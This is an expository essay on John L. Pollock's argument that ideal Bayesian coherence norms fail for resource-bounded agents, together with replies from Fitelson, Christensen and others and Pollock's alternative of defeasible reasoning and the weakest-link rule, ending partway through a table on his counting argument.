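# John L. Pollock's Critique of Ideal Bayesian Rationality for Agents with Limited Resources

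## What does the Bayesian ideal ask of an agent, and what was Pollock's complaint?

John L. Pollock (1940–2009) was an American philosopher at the University of Arizona who worked mostly on epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. He also built OSCAR, a computer program that reasons as his theories prescribe. For much of his career he opposed Bayesianism, a family of theories that explain rational belief and choice in terms of probability. His main objection in later years was that these theories fit only imaginary agents who can reason without limit. Every real agent is resource-bounded, meaning that it has limited memory, computing power and time. Pollock wanted to know what such an agent should believe and do, and he held that the Bayesians had not answered that question.

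### Degrees of belief and the rules of probability

Bayesians start from the observation that people hold beliefs more or less firmly. By the convention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that a thing is so has a degree of belief of 0.8 in it. The scale runs from 0 to 1. Degrees of belief are coherent when they obey the rules of probability, and three axioms are enough to generate those rules:

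1. No proposition has a probability below 0.
2. Every tautology has a probability of 1. A tautology is a statement true by its logical form alone, such as "it will rain or it won't", whether or not anyone has noticed.
3. If P and Q cannot both be true, then prob(P or Q) = prob(P) + prob(Q).

These requirements imply that a coherent agent has exactly the same confidence in any two logically equivalent statements, even where a logician would need a month to see that they are equivalent. Since P and not-P cannot both be true, and "P or not-P" is a tautology, the probabilities of P and not-P must add up to 1. Suppose that P and Q are logically equivalent. Then P and not-Q cannot both be true, and "P or not-Q" is a tautology, so prob(P) + prob(not-Q) = 1. But prob(not-Q) is 1 − prob(Q), so prob(P) = prob(Q).

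In *Epistemology and Probability* (1983), Pollock noted that some Bayesians use "subjective probability" to mean the degree of belief a person actually has. Most use it to mean the degree of belief the person rationally ought to have, because people's actual degrees of belief do not normally obey the probability axioms. Pollock came to doubt that there is any single degree of belief a real agent ought to have.

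### Learning and choosing

The axioms constrain an agent's degrees of belief at one moment, and a further rule, conditionalization, covers how they change. When an agent learns E, its new probability for P should be its old probability for P given E, which is prob(P and E) divided by prob(E).

Take a farmer who is wondering whether it will rain before evening and has not yet looked at the barometer. She has these degrees of belief in the four possible combinations:

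| | Barometer falling | Barometer steady |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Dry | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Her confidence in rain is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. She then sees that the barometer is falling, which rules out the two "steady" cases. The remaining two add up to 0.40, so she divides each by 0.40 to bring the total back to 1, which gives 0.60 for rain and 0.40 for dry. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* separates two stages in such a change. First, the farmer's confidence that the barometer is falling goes to 1 because she sees it, without any inference. She then infers the change from 0.30 to 0.60 for rain, and conditionalization is the rule for that inference.

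The Bayesian treatment of action rests on expected value. Pollock, in *Against Optimality* (2006), gave a compact statement of what he called classical decision theory, the body of ideas that descends from Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage, Richard Jeffrey and others. The agent has a set of alternative actions and a list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. It knows how probable each outcome is given each action. It also has a utility measure U, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The expected value of an action A is then

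EV(A) = Σ U(O) × prob(O | A),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes O. An action is optimal if no alternative has a higher expected value, and the theory requires the agent to choose an optimal action.

Suppose the farmer is deciding whether to cut her hay today. Cutting is worth 100 to her if the day stays dry and −50 if rain spoils the hay. Waiting is worth 20 either way. Before she looks at the barometer, cutting has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55, so she should cut. After she looks, it has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−50) = 10, so she should wait.

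She can do all this by hand because she has only four combinations to consider and two actions to compare. But the ideal covers everything the agent has an opinion about and every action it could take.

### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms is the Dutch book argument, which begins by linking confidence to betting. In this argument, an agent whose degree of belief in P is r should regard r dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if P is true and nothing if P is false.

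Suppose the farmer is 0.6 confident that it will rain and also 0.6 confident that it will stay dry. A bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it stays dry, for 60 cents each. She considers both prices fair. But she has spent $1.20 and exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If her two degrees of belief were both 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1, and she would again lose 20 cents.

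Whenever an agent's degrees of belief break the axioms, and only then, there is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own standards but together guarantee a loss. Defenders of the argument conclude that incoherence is irrational.

Pollock rejected the argument as early as 1983, on grounds unrelated to limited resources. He thought it conflated three questions: how good a person's reasons are for believing something, whether believing it is to the person's advantage, and whether betting on it is. A sure loss bears on the question about betting but does not settle the question about reasons, which is the one epistemologists care about.

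### The complaint

Bayesians do not suppose that people do any of this perfectly. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, described formal epistemologists as studying ideals, such as coherence, that human beings could never fully realize, and he thought the approach defensible. Eder, in *Evidential Probabilities and Credences*, likewise took Bayesianism to be fundamentally about ideal rationality. So Pollock and his opponents agree about human limits but disagree about what those limits imply for a theory of rationality.

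A 1986 example from Christopher Cherniak, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, illustrates how severe the limits are. An agent with 140 logically independent beliefs could check them for consistency by going through every combination of true and false. There are 2^140 combinations, a number with 43 digits, and according to the encyclopedia an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them. Cleverer methods are often much faster, but no known method is fast in every case. Coherence is at least as demanding as consistency, because an agent who is certain of several propositions is coherent only if they can all be true together.

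Pollock, in *Epistemology*, a set of interview answers from 2008, stated his complaint through a similar case. Philosophers often claim that an ideal agent should believe all the logical consequences of its beliefs. "But we, as real resource-bounded agents, cannot do that," he replied, and so it is not something we should do. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The ideal requires an agent to do certain things, such as believe every consequence of what it believes.
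2. No real agent can do them.
3. What an agent cannot do is not something it should do.
4. So the ideal does not state what a real agent should believe or do.

The third step is a version of the principle that philosophers call "ought implies can". Pollock turned the conclusion into a complaint against Bayesianism by adding a view about what philosophy is for. He thought people come to philosophy wondering what they should believe, what they should do and how they should decide. Those questions are about themselves, with the limits they have, so an account of what some mythical agent would do doesn't answer them.

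Pollock knew the usual reply that real agents can only approximate rationality, so philosophers should study the perfect case. He allowed that one can define "rationality" this way, but it was never what interested him. This complaint is fairly mild, since a Bayesian could grant it and keep studying ideals. In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), Pollock went further and maintained that subjective probability "makes no sense as applied to realistic agents". If that is right, a real agent has no subjective probabilities that could approximate the ideal. The mild complaint does not entail this stronger claim, so he needed separate arguments for it.

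### Ideal and real rationality

Pollock called the standards that would fit an agent with no limits on reasoning or memory ideal rationality. He called the standards for what an agent should believe and do, given the limits it actually has, real rationality. He put his own question as "What should I do given that I am who I am".

A chess player with three minutes left on her clock cannot search the whole game. A player without limits would do so and make the best move, meaning one that a complete search could not improve on. The real player is physically able to make that move, but she can't find out in time which one it is. She needs to know which lines to examine first, when to stop, and what to play if she has to stop early. A theory of real rationality provides procedural norms, which are rules for how to proceed, step by step, from where she is now.

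This leaves open what "should" means, and Adam Morton, a philosopher at the University of Alberta, thought that Pollock's own wording did not settle it. According to Morton's review of *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock's "should" concerned the best design for an agent with limited memory and calculating power. Such a design is not necessarily good advice for human beings, who also make mistakes when they follow intricate procedures. Pollock was not asking which procedures they could profitably try to follow. The interview partly supports Morton's reading. Pollock there described epistemology as part of designing a rational cognizer, though he also said that he wanted to know how he himself should decide what to believe.

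The idea of a theory for limited agents predates Pollock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces it to Herbert Simon, who in 1955 called for an account of rational behavior compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. Simon's term "bounded rationality" now covers a wide range of work, some of it purely descriptive. Pollock's project was entirely normative, and he wanted norms exact enough to program.

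Pollock began building a program called OSCAR in 1985 to test his theory of reasoning. He had found that rules of reasoning that work in simple cases can produce absurd results in complicated ones, and that philosophers often cannot tell just by thinking what a theory implies about a complicated case. A program can apply the theory to such cases automatically. When OSCAR went wrong, as new versions almost always did at first, he looked for the cause and revised the theory. The core of the program is a system of defeasible reasoning, in which the agent may have to withdraw conclusions after new information or further thought. For example, if something looks red, that is a good reason to believe it is red, unless one learns that a red lamp is shining on it.

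According to Pollock's home page, OSCAR had the first defeasible reasoner able to work in a logic as rich as first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". No mechanical procedure can decide, for every set of statements in that logic, whether the set is consistent. A program that waited for a guarantee of consistency before drawing any conclusions might wait forever, so OSCAR draws conclusions first and retracts them if it later finds a problem with them. Pollock generalized this point in a 1995 passage, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that a theory of rationality cannot be correct unless someone could implement it. A theory that requires unlimited computation does not meet that condition.

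### The main texts

The complaint about limited resources came fairly late. *Epistemology and Probability*, published in the journal *Synthese* in 1983, attacks Bayesianism on other grounds. It is mainly about the structure of reasoning, and one of its cases is a fair lottery with a million tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. If high probability were enough to make a proposition worthy of belief, one could believe of every ticket that it will lose, and these beliefs together contradict the fact that one will win. Pollock concluded that high probability is not enough, and that probability has no central role in epistemology. This argument does not depend on how much an agent can compute. The paper even uses an ideal reasoner of its own. In Pollock's terminology, a proposition is warranted for a person if that person would become justified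 in believing it as an ideal reasoner.

By 2006 the agent's limits had become central to Pollock's argument. *Thinking about Acting*, the fullest statement of his position, discusses ideal and real rationality in its opening chapter, then turns to values, probabilities and decisions. Pollock argued there that real agents cannot, for computational reasons, base their values on a ranking of preferences. He replaced subjective probabilities with objective ones, which depend on how things are in the world rather than on anyone's confidence, so he was never objecting to probability itself. He also kept a form of expected value for evaluating plans, but denied that a rational agent must look for the plan with the highest expected value.

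*Against Optimality*, published the same year in *Computational Intelligence*, makes the same denial to researchers who build planning programs, with a planetary rover on unknown ground as the leading example. Pollock's first complaint, and the only one about limited resources, was that no real agent could complete the search for an optimal plan. His second was that, outside artificially small problems, there is no well-defined optimal plan to find.

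In the last of the main texts, *Problems for Bayesian Epistemology*, Pollock goes through the different ways of making sense of subjective probability and argues that each fails for real agents. Pollock's *Publications* (2013), the list on his website, still gave the paper as forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies* four years after his death. It seems never to have appeared there and is best treated as a manuscript.

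## Can an agent with limited reasoning have coherent degrees of belief?

*Problems for Bayesian Epistemology* defends the stronger of Pollock's two claims, that a real agent has no subjective probabilities. Pollock considers various ways a Bayesian might connect the probability axioms to a real person's opinions, and objects to each. The simplest is to identify subjective probabilities with the person's actual degrees of belief. He objects that these can violate the axioms even when the person has done nothing wrong.

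### The tautology problem

Pollock's example is a sentence about Camp David, the American president's country retreat. It has the form

[P if and only if (Q and not-P)] implies not-Q.

One sentence of the form "[P if and only if (Q and not-P)], then not-Q" is "If the president is at Camp David if and only if the vice president is there and the president is not, then the vice president is not there." Few people could say at first sight whether that has to be true, but it is a tautology with a short proof. Suppose the part in square brackets is true. If P were true, "Q and not-P" would also be true, which would make P false. So P is false, and "Q and not-P" is false too, because it has the same truth value as P. Since not-P is true, Q must be false.

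The second axiom requires a coherent agent to have a degree of belief of 1 in this sentence. If degrees of belief work as betting prices, she should be willing to stake any sum on it to win a cent. Pollock pointed out that someone who has not worked out that the sentence is true would refuse such a bet, and would be sensible to do so. Her degree of belief is therefore below 1, which makes her incoherent.

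A Bayesian can answer with the Dutch book argument. Suppose the agent's degree of belief in the sentence is 0.7. A bookmaker buys from her, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Because the sentence is true wherever the president is, she is certain to lose 30 cents. Pollock replied that an agent who has not discovered a logical equivalence is ignorant rather than irrational. She loses money because the bookmaker knows the equivalence and she doesn't.

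This seems right as a verdict on the agent. She can hardly be at fault for not finishing a minute's reasoning in a second, and harder sentences could take years of reasoning. But her ignorance differs from ignorance of the weather, because she could remove it by thinking, without any new evidence. So a Bayesian can agree that she is not to blame and still maintain that her opinions have a defect.

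### Fitelson's reply

The philosopher Branden Fitelson replied to the version of this argument in Pollock's *Thinking about Acting*. He first pointed out that Pollock's list of axioms omits the rule that no probability is below 0. An agent could therefore satisfy the list by assigning a probability of 2 to A and −1 to not-A, since these add up to 1. The standard axioms exclude such numbers, but adopting them does not help the Bayesian with the Camp David sentence, because they also give every tautology a probability of 1.

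Fitelson's more important reply is to Pollock's claim that every necessary truth must have a probability of 1. According to Fitelson, the standard probability axioms require this only of tautologies in some chosen language, which are sentences whose truth depends only on words like "and", "or" and "not". A Bayesian can treat any deeper logical claim as a simple sentence with no internal structure, so an agent can be uncertain of it without being incoherent. Daniel Garber developed this method in 1983.

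A student may be certain of some geometrical axioms, A, without knowing whether a theorem, B, follows from them. Garber's method adds a sentence C, which the modeller reads as "A entails B". Suppose the student's degree of belief in C is 0.6, and her degree of belief in B given that A does not entail B is 0.3. She understands entailment, so prob(B | A and C) = 1. Her degree of belief in B is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, and she is coherent even if B does follow from A. When she finds the proof, she conditionalizes on C, and her degree of belief in B rises to 1.

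This handles many cases, but not the Camp David sentence. Any language of this kind that contains P and Q also contains every combination of them, including that sentence, to which the axioms assign probability 1. A modeller could avoid this by dropping P or Q from the language, but the model would then omit some of the agent's opinions about who is at Camp David. Fitelson conceded that people sometimes lack justification for believing even simple tautologies, and that Garber's method does not solve this problem. Extending the method also weakens the axioms, which no longer enforce whatever logic the modeller excuses the agent from knowing.

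### The uniqueness problem

A Bayesian can instead accept that actual degrees of belief are often incoherent, and define subjective probability as the degree of belief that the agent rationally ought to have. Pollock replied that there may be no such degree. He imagined an agent with degrees of belief of 0.5 in P, 0.7 in Q, 0.8 in "P or Q" and 0.3 in "P and Q". The axioms imply that

prob(P or Q) = prob(P) + prob(Q) − prob(P and Q),

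where the subtraction prevents the overlap from counting twice. The right-hand side comes to 0.9, so the agent is incoherent. She can repair this by changing any one of the four numbers:

| Number changed | P | Q | P or Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| P or Q | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| P and Q | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

She could also change several numbers by smaller amounts, in infinitely many ways. The axioms give no reason to prefer any of these repairs, and Pollock concluded that there is no one set of degrees of belief that she ought to have. Which repair she chooses can affect what she does. For example, if a ticket costs 45 cents and pays $1 if P is true, she expects to gain 5 cents by buying it when her degree of belief in P is 0.5 and to lose 5 cents when it is 0.4.

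An obvious response is that she should move to the nearest coherent set. Suppose she measures distance by adding up the squares of the changes. The single nearest coherent set then spreads the discrepancy of 0.1 equally over the four numbers, which gives 0.475, 0.675, 0.825 and 0.325. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, proved that for a broad class of distance measures, exactly one coherent set is nearest if any lies at a finite distance from the agent's own.

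Accuracy gives her a reason to make this move. The penalty for each degree of belief is its squared distance from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false. A lower total of the four penalties means greater accuracy.

| What is true | Original numbers | Least-squares repair | P lowered to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both P and Q | 0.8700 | 0.8675 | 0.9800 |
| Only P | 0.8700 | 0.8675 | 0.9800 |
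| Only Q | 0.4700 | 0.4675 | 0.3800 |
| Neither | 1.4700 | 1.4675 | 1.3800 |

The least-squares repair scores better than the original numbers whatever turns out to be true. Each of Pollock's four repairs scores worse than the original numbers in some cases. For example, lowering the degree of belief in P to 0.4 scores worse if P is true. So the least-squares repair is better than his four, at least by this score.

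The repair depends on the distance measure, however. Hess and Levine also discuss binary KL divergence, a measure from information theory that counts a change more heavily when the number is close to 0 or 1. For Pollock's agent, the nearest coherent set by this measure is about 0.4701, 0.6742, 0.8185 and 0.3258. The two repairs are close, but each is guaranteed to improve accuracy only by its own measure. If P is true, the KL repair has a squared-error penalty of about 0.874, slightly worse than the original 0.870. If P and Q are both false, the least-squares repair is likewise worse than the original numbers by the logarithmic score that goes with KL divergence. A Bayesian who thinks there is one right repair therefore has to argue for one measure over the others.

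Many Bayesians do not think there is a single set of degrees of belief that an agent ought to have. They treat coherence much as logicians treat consistency, as a condition that rules out some combinations of opinions and allows many others. Two rational people with the same evidence can then have different degrees of belief. The uniqueness problem, as Pollock states it, therefore fails against these Bayesians. But they still need to tell the agent what to do before she has reached a coherent set. If she has more than a handful of beliefs, finding one can require more checking than she can finish with limited resources.

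Incoherence also causes trouble when she learns something. Suppose she learns Q and wants a new degree of belief in not-P. To conditionalize, she must divide prob(Q and not-P) by prob(Q), which is 0.7. If she calculates prob(Q and not-P) by subtracting prob(P and Q) from prob(Q), she gets 0.4, and her new degree of belief is 0.57. If she subtracts prob(P) from prob(P or Q), she gets 0.3, and her new degree of belief is 0.43. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, observe that the standard rule is undefined for such an agent. They extend an argument for conditionalization that resembles the Dutch book argument but has bets at different times, and derive a condition on plans for updating that applies whether or not the agent starts out coherent. Bayesian norms can therefore apply to an incoherent agent, although they differ from the textbook ones.

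### Ideal agents and preferences

One could try to avoid these problems by defining a real agent's subjective probabilities as the degrees of belief she would have if she were ideal. Pollock thought that both problems would then arise again. An ideal agent is certain of the Camp David sentence, but that does not make it reasonable for a real agent who has not proved it to bet her savings on it. An agent who starts with Pollock's incoherent numbers could also become ideal in many ways, each leading to different degrees of belief.

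Christensen thinks ideal agents are worth studying but warns against copying their opinions. An ideal agent might be confident that there are conscious beings who can't remember ever making a cognitive error. That confidence would result from the agent's own perfection and would give the rest of us no reason to share it.

Another retreat is to define subjective probability through preferences, using representation theorems. According to these theorems, of which Savage's is the best known, if an agent's preferences among options satisfy certain conditions, there is a probability function and a utility measure such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected value. The agent need not have any numbers in mind. For example, suppose a farmer is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if a ball drawn at random from an urn is red. If 30 of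 the urn's 100 balls are red, her subjective probability for rain is 0.3.

But the theorems apply only to agents whose preferences satisfy the conditions. Under these conditions, logically equivalent options count as the same option, so an agent should be indifferent between a dollar and a ticket that pays a dollar if the Camp David sentence is true. Someone who has not worked out that the sentence is a tautology will prefer the dollar. If the Bayesian answers that she ought to be indifferent, the tautology problem returns. The uniqueness problem also returns, because she could revise a faulty set of preferences in more than one way.

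Another condition is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. David Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, describes a car buyer who violates it. The buyer picks the cheaper of two cars unless their prices differ by less than $1,000, in which case the buyer picks the one with the higher safety rating. Car A costs $19,000 and has four stars, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. The buyer chooses A over B and B over C because they are safer, but C over A because it is $1,200 cheaper. No utility measure can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. A buyer who always took the cheapest car would have transitive preferences, but would give up any amount of safety to save a dollar. For an agent who relies on simple rules, the less coherent rule can therefore be the better one.

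### Probabilities from sampling

Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, looks for subjective probabilities in the workings of a limited mind, rather than in an idealized agent or set of preferences as these retreats do. He treats inference as probabilistic sampling, in which the mind deals with an uncertain question by generating possibilities at random. On this view, an agent's subjective probability for rain is its propensity to generate rainy possibilities. A farmer with a propensity of 0.3 might imagine only five afternoons before deciding what to do, find that two are rainy, and act as if the chance of rain were 0.4.

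Sampling gives an agent some coherence without any checking. Suppose her mind generates whole scenarios, each of which settles whether P is true and whether Q is true. The propensities for P, Q, "P or Q" and "P and Q" then fit together because they all come from the same stock of scenarios. She might still report incoherent numbers like Pollock's if she drew a few new scenarios for each question.

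Icard cites behavioral evidence that human minds work roughly like this. If they do, Pollock was wrong that subjective probability makes no sense for realistic agents. Sampling coherently does not show that an agent ought to have the propensities she has, since she could do so and still be badly wrong about the weather. Sampling also does not explain why people hesitate over the Camp David sentence. That sentence is true in every possible scenario, so a mind that sampled scenarios and evaluated it correctly in each would never find a counterexample.

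### Coherence as an ideal to approach

More commonly, defenders of the coherence requirement concede that no human being is coherent but deny that this counts against the requirement. Christensen rejects the assumption that "ought" implies "can" for judgments of rationality. He points out that when we call a paranoid schizophrenic irrational, we don't imply that the person is able to do better. He compares coherence to perfect efficiency in a car, which no engineer can achieve, although a more efficient car is better, other things being equal. If he is right, Pollock's complaint fails because it relies on "ought implies can". But this defense concerns how to evaluate an agent's beliefs, while Pollock was asking for guidance, which Christensen doubts philosophers are especially well equipped to provide.

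The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a doubt about a related comparison between ideal agents and idealized models in physics. Physicists who start by ignoring friction add it later and get a more accurate theory, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final.

If coherence is an ideal to approach, there has to be a way to tell who is closer to it. Simply dividing agents into coherent and incoherent puts nearly everyone in the same class. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, therefore compared ways of measuring how incoherent an agent is overall. In her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2020), she argues that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

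Pollock's numbers give this claim some support. If his agent moves halfway toward the least-squares repair, her penalty falls by about 0.0019 whatever is true. If she instead lowers P to 0.4, she becomes coherent but may become less accurate. A move in the right direction is therefore certain to help her, but other changes that reduce her incoherence may not.

Thorstad argues that limited agents often have to choose between coherence and accuracy. An agent with several rules of thumb can judge more accurately by fitting the rule to the problem, but will sometimes reach conflicting answers to similar problems. Marc-Kevin Daoust makes a related argument from the theory of the second best, which holds that approximating an ideal can be suboptimal when circumstances are not ideal. He argues that this also happens in Bayesian settings. Both arguments count against telling limited agents to be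 as coherent as they can, though perfect coherence could still be best for an agent who could achieve it.

Christensen himself raises a worry that is harder to answer. Suppose he has proved a theorem T and checked the proof several times. He knows that he sometimes makes mistakes, so he should give some small degree of belief, say 0.01, to the possibility that a slip in his reasoning has led him to believe T when it is false. His degree of belief in not-T should then be at least 0.01 and his degree of belief in T at most 0.99, but coherence requires 1. He may be able to be certain of T, but certainty would still be irrational. Christensen concludes that respect for logic conflicts with respect for evidence about one's own reliability, though both are ideals of ours. This damages the comparison with cars, because here a step toward coherence makes his beliefs less rational.

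Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that a version of the theory built on computable mathematics can describe more realistic agents without losing much generality. This removes only part of the idealization, because a problem is computable if some procedure would eventually solve it, however long that takes. The consistency check in Cherniak's example is computable, but it would take longer than anyone could wait.

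Jennifer Carr argued in 2022 that only evaluations by ideal standards are robust, meaning that they do not rest on convention or shift seriously with context. A standard for limited agents has to specify which limits excuse a failure, and it seems hard to do that without some arbitrariness. Daoust replied in *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) that idealized theory cannot deliver robust norms by itself, because someone has to confirm that its central results also hold in other contexts. Pollock could have accepted much of what Carr says about standards for limited agents. His question was about particular agents, so he would have expected the answer to change with their limits.

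## What should an agent believe when it cannot finish its reasoning?

Pollock's answer starts from the fact that reasoning about the world has no natural end. An agent can use its conclusions to draw more, and any new one might give it a reason to withdraw an old one. The agent has to act in the meantime, and it cannot follow a rule such as "believe whatever all your evidence supports in the end" because it never reaches the end. Pollock therefore wanted procedural norms that specify, at each step, what the agent may conclude and what it must withdraw, given what it has worked out so far.

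Some of these norms concern when to skip reasoning. Pollock's draft chapter *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* describes "quick and inflexible" mental processes, such as the one that lets people catch a baseball without calculating its path. It is fast because it relies on the assumption that nothing will interfere with the ball, so it fails if the ball is about to hit a telephone pole. Reasoning is slow but can deal with any kind of situation. A rational agent therefore accepts the output of the quick processes unless it has a reason not to, and lets reasoning override that output when there is time.

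### Justified and warranted belief

Most of an agent's reasons are defeasible, and Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating them. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt only the connection between the original reason and the conclusion. In *The Need for an Epistemology*, Pollock imagined a Mars rover that has learned that redder sand is usually softer. The sand ahead looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. But the sun is setting, which makes sand look redder, so this reason is undercut even though nothing shows that the sand is some other color.

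Further thought can produce a defeater just as new information can. Suppose a traveler believes that a shop is open, because it opens on weekdays and today is Monday. Then she remembers that today is a public holiday, when most shops close, so she withdraws her conclusion. A minute later she remembers that this shop is in the airport, and that airport shops stay open on holidays. She knew all these facts from the start, but her belief was justified, then unjustified, then justified again, because whether a belief is justified depends on the reasoning the agent has done so far.

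Whether the belief is warranted did not change in those few minutes, since that depends on all the relevant reasoning she could do. If nothing else she knows bears on the matter, it was warranted throughout. When the reasoning could go on forever, warrant needs a more careful definition. Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, reports Pollock's 1995 definition, under which a conclusion is warranted if it is justified at some stage of the reasoning and at every later stage. The agent usually cannot tell whether it has reached that stage, so it can only follow norms for justified belief and be ready to change its mind.

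### Where the norms come from

Pollock thought that people already know how to reason, much as they know how to speak their language, and that the epistemologist's task is to state the rules they follow. Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence from her performance, which includes slips she would correct if she noticed them. Pollock applied this distinction to the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show a red face, a black face, a nine and a ten, and the task is to choose which cards one must turn over to find out whether every card with a red face has an even number on the other side. Most people choose the red card and the ten. The right answer is the red card and the nine, since a red face behind the nine would refute the claim. People see this easily once someone explains it, and Pollock used their considered judgment, rather than their first answer, to identify the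 rules of reasoning.

In *Irrationality and Cognition*, Pollock concluded that a theory of rationality describes contingent features of a cognitive architecture, the built-in organization of an agent's thinking. The norms have authority over us because the same architecture makes us tend to want to correct violations when we detect them.

David Hitchcock, a philosopher who endorsed most of Pollock's theory, thought this account was incomplete. He compared Pollock's norms to the statement that a car should turn left when the driver turns the steering wheel left. That statement describes how cars normally work, but it doesn't establish that a steering wheel is a good way to control a car. Human ways of reasoning might likewise be badly designed in places. Evolution does not guarantee good design, since it also left us with the appendix. Defending our norms by appealing to evolutionary theory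 would also be circular, because biologists relied on those norms to establish the theory.

Hitchcock found a better foundation in Pollock's second approach, which treats rationality as the solution to the problem of designing an agent that can survive in its environment. Any such agent would need defeasible reasoning, because it cannot deduce how things are from how they look, or deduce facts about unobserved cases from observed ones. Other features could vary. For example, people usually form a belief about a thing directly from seeing it, without first forming a belief about how it looks, but Pollock saw no reason why another agent could not take the extra step.

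The design approach supports the general outline of Pollock's theory better than its details, as Hitchcock recognized. One such detail is Pollock's rule for how strongly an argument supports its conclusion, which he defended partly as an accurate description of how people treat arguments. That defense does not show whether people are right to treat arguments that way.

### The weakest-link rule

Pollock denied that degrees of justification obey the rules of probability. One of his reasons was the tautology problem. A proof can make belief in a tautology justified without raising its probability, which was 1 all along. Another reason concerned arguments with several premises. If two independent premises each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true is only 0.81. Pollock calculated in 1983 that the probability would typically fall to about 0.65 after four lines of an argument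 built from such premises, and below 0.5 after seven. In a later version, which Hitchcock retells, an engineer computes the size of a bridge girder from 100 pieces of information, each with a probability of 0.99. If they are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.37. Pollock thought it absurd to conclude that she could not justifiably rely on her result.

Pollock proposed instead that an argument is only as good as its weakest link. Its conclusion is only as justified as its least justified premise or its weakest reason, whichever is lower. A long argument is no worse than a short one if its steps are equally good.

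The weakest-link rule is also easy to apply, because the agent only has to keep track of the lowest number so far. Combining probabilities takes more information. If P and Q each have a probability of 0.9, the probability of "P and Q" can be anything from 0.8 to 0.9, so the agent also needs to know the probability of Q given P. Pollock borrowed from Gilbert Harman the point that an agent cannot store all the conditional probabilities it might need. For 300 propositions there would be about 10^90 of them, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

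Fitelson's reply uses a result from the philosopher Ernest Adams. The uncertainty of a proposition is 1 minus its probability. In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is never greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. So if two premises each have a probability of at least 0.95, anything that follows from them has a probability of at least 0.90. A Bayesian could call a belief justified if its probability is at least 0.90, and highly justified if it is at least 0.95. Anything she deduced from two highly justified premises would then be justified, and she would not need to calculate its probability.

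This also solves much of the storage problem, although Fitelson did not present it that way, because adding up uncertainties requires no information about how the premises are related. But the agent can only reason so far, since a conclusion that is merely justified cannot serve as a highly justified premise for the next argument. The engineer's uncertainties add up to 1, so the method cannot guarantee that her conclusion has any probability above 0. That seems right, because if each figure has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, her calculation probably contains an error, and she should check the figures or build in a large margin of safety.

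Hitchcock was more impressed by Pollock's argument that Bayesian reasoning defeats itself. Suppose a reasoner calculates that "P or Q" has a probability of 0.99, from the premises that P has a probability of 0.50, Q has 0.49, and P and Q together have 0. She is not certain of these premises, so before she accepts the result she needs to know how probable it is. That requires more premises of the same kind, and so on without end. This is a problem for an agent who has to derive all her degrees of belief by explicit argument. An agent whose degrees of belief come from some other process, such as the sampling Icard describes, can have them without arguing for them first.

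Pollock combined the weakest-link rule with the more surprising rule that two separate arguments for a conclusion justify it no more than the stronger one does alone. Two independent witnesses normally seem better than one, which Pollock explained by treating their agreement as a single new reason, usually stronger than either testimony alone. But in a community where people backed up each other's stories only when the stories were invented, agreement would make a story less credible. Hitchcock briefly looked for counterexamples and found none. In 2002 Pollock reaffirmed both rules but now allowed that a defeater too weak to defeat an argument outright may still reduce the justification of its conclusion. This moved him closer to the Bayesian view, on which even weak contrary evidence lowers a probability.

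### The counting argument

Pollock's most vivid argument against treating justification as probability is that it would leave people hardly able to count anything. Suppose that a belief is justified if its probability is at least 0.9, and that someone looking at 100 apples is exactly 0.9 confident that each one is an apple. Each of the 100 beliefs is justified. But if justification follows the rules of probability, she can justifiably conclude only that there are at least 86 apples. Likewise, a father who is 0.9 confident of each of his three daughters could justifiably believe only that he has at least two.

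The calculations are correct if the possible errors are independent and each degree of belief is exactly at the threshold. The results depend mostly on the second assumption. The table compares Pollock's figure of 0.9 for each item with a figure of 0.999.

| Conclusion | Each item at 0.9 | Each item at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Three daughters | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| At least two daughters | 0.972 | over 0.9999 |
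| 100 apples | 0.00003 | 0.905 |
| At least 99 apples | 0.0003 | 0.995 |
| At least 86 apples | 0.927 | over 0.9999 |

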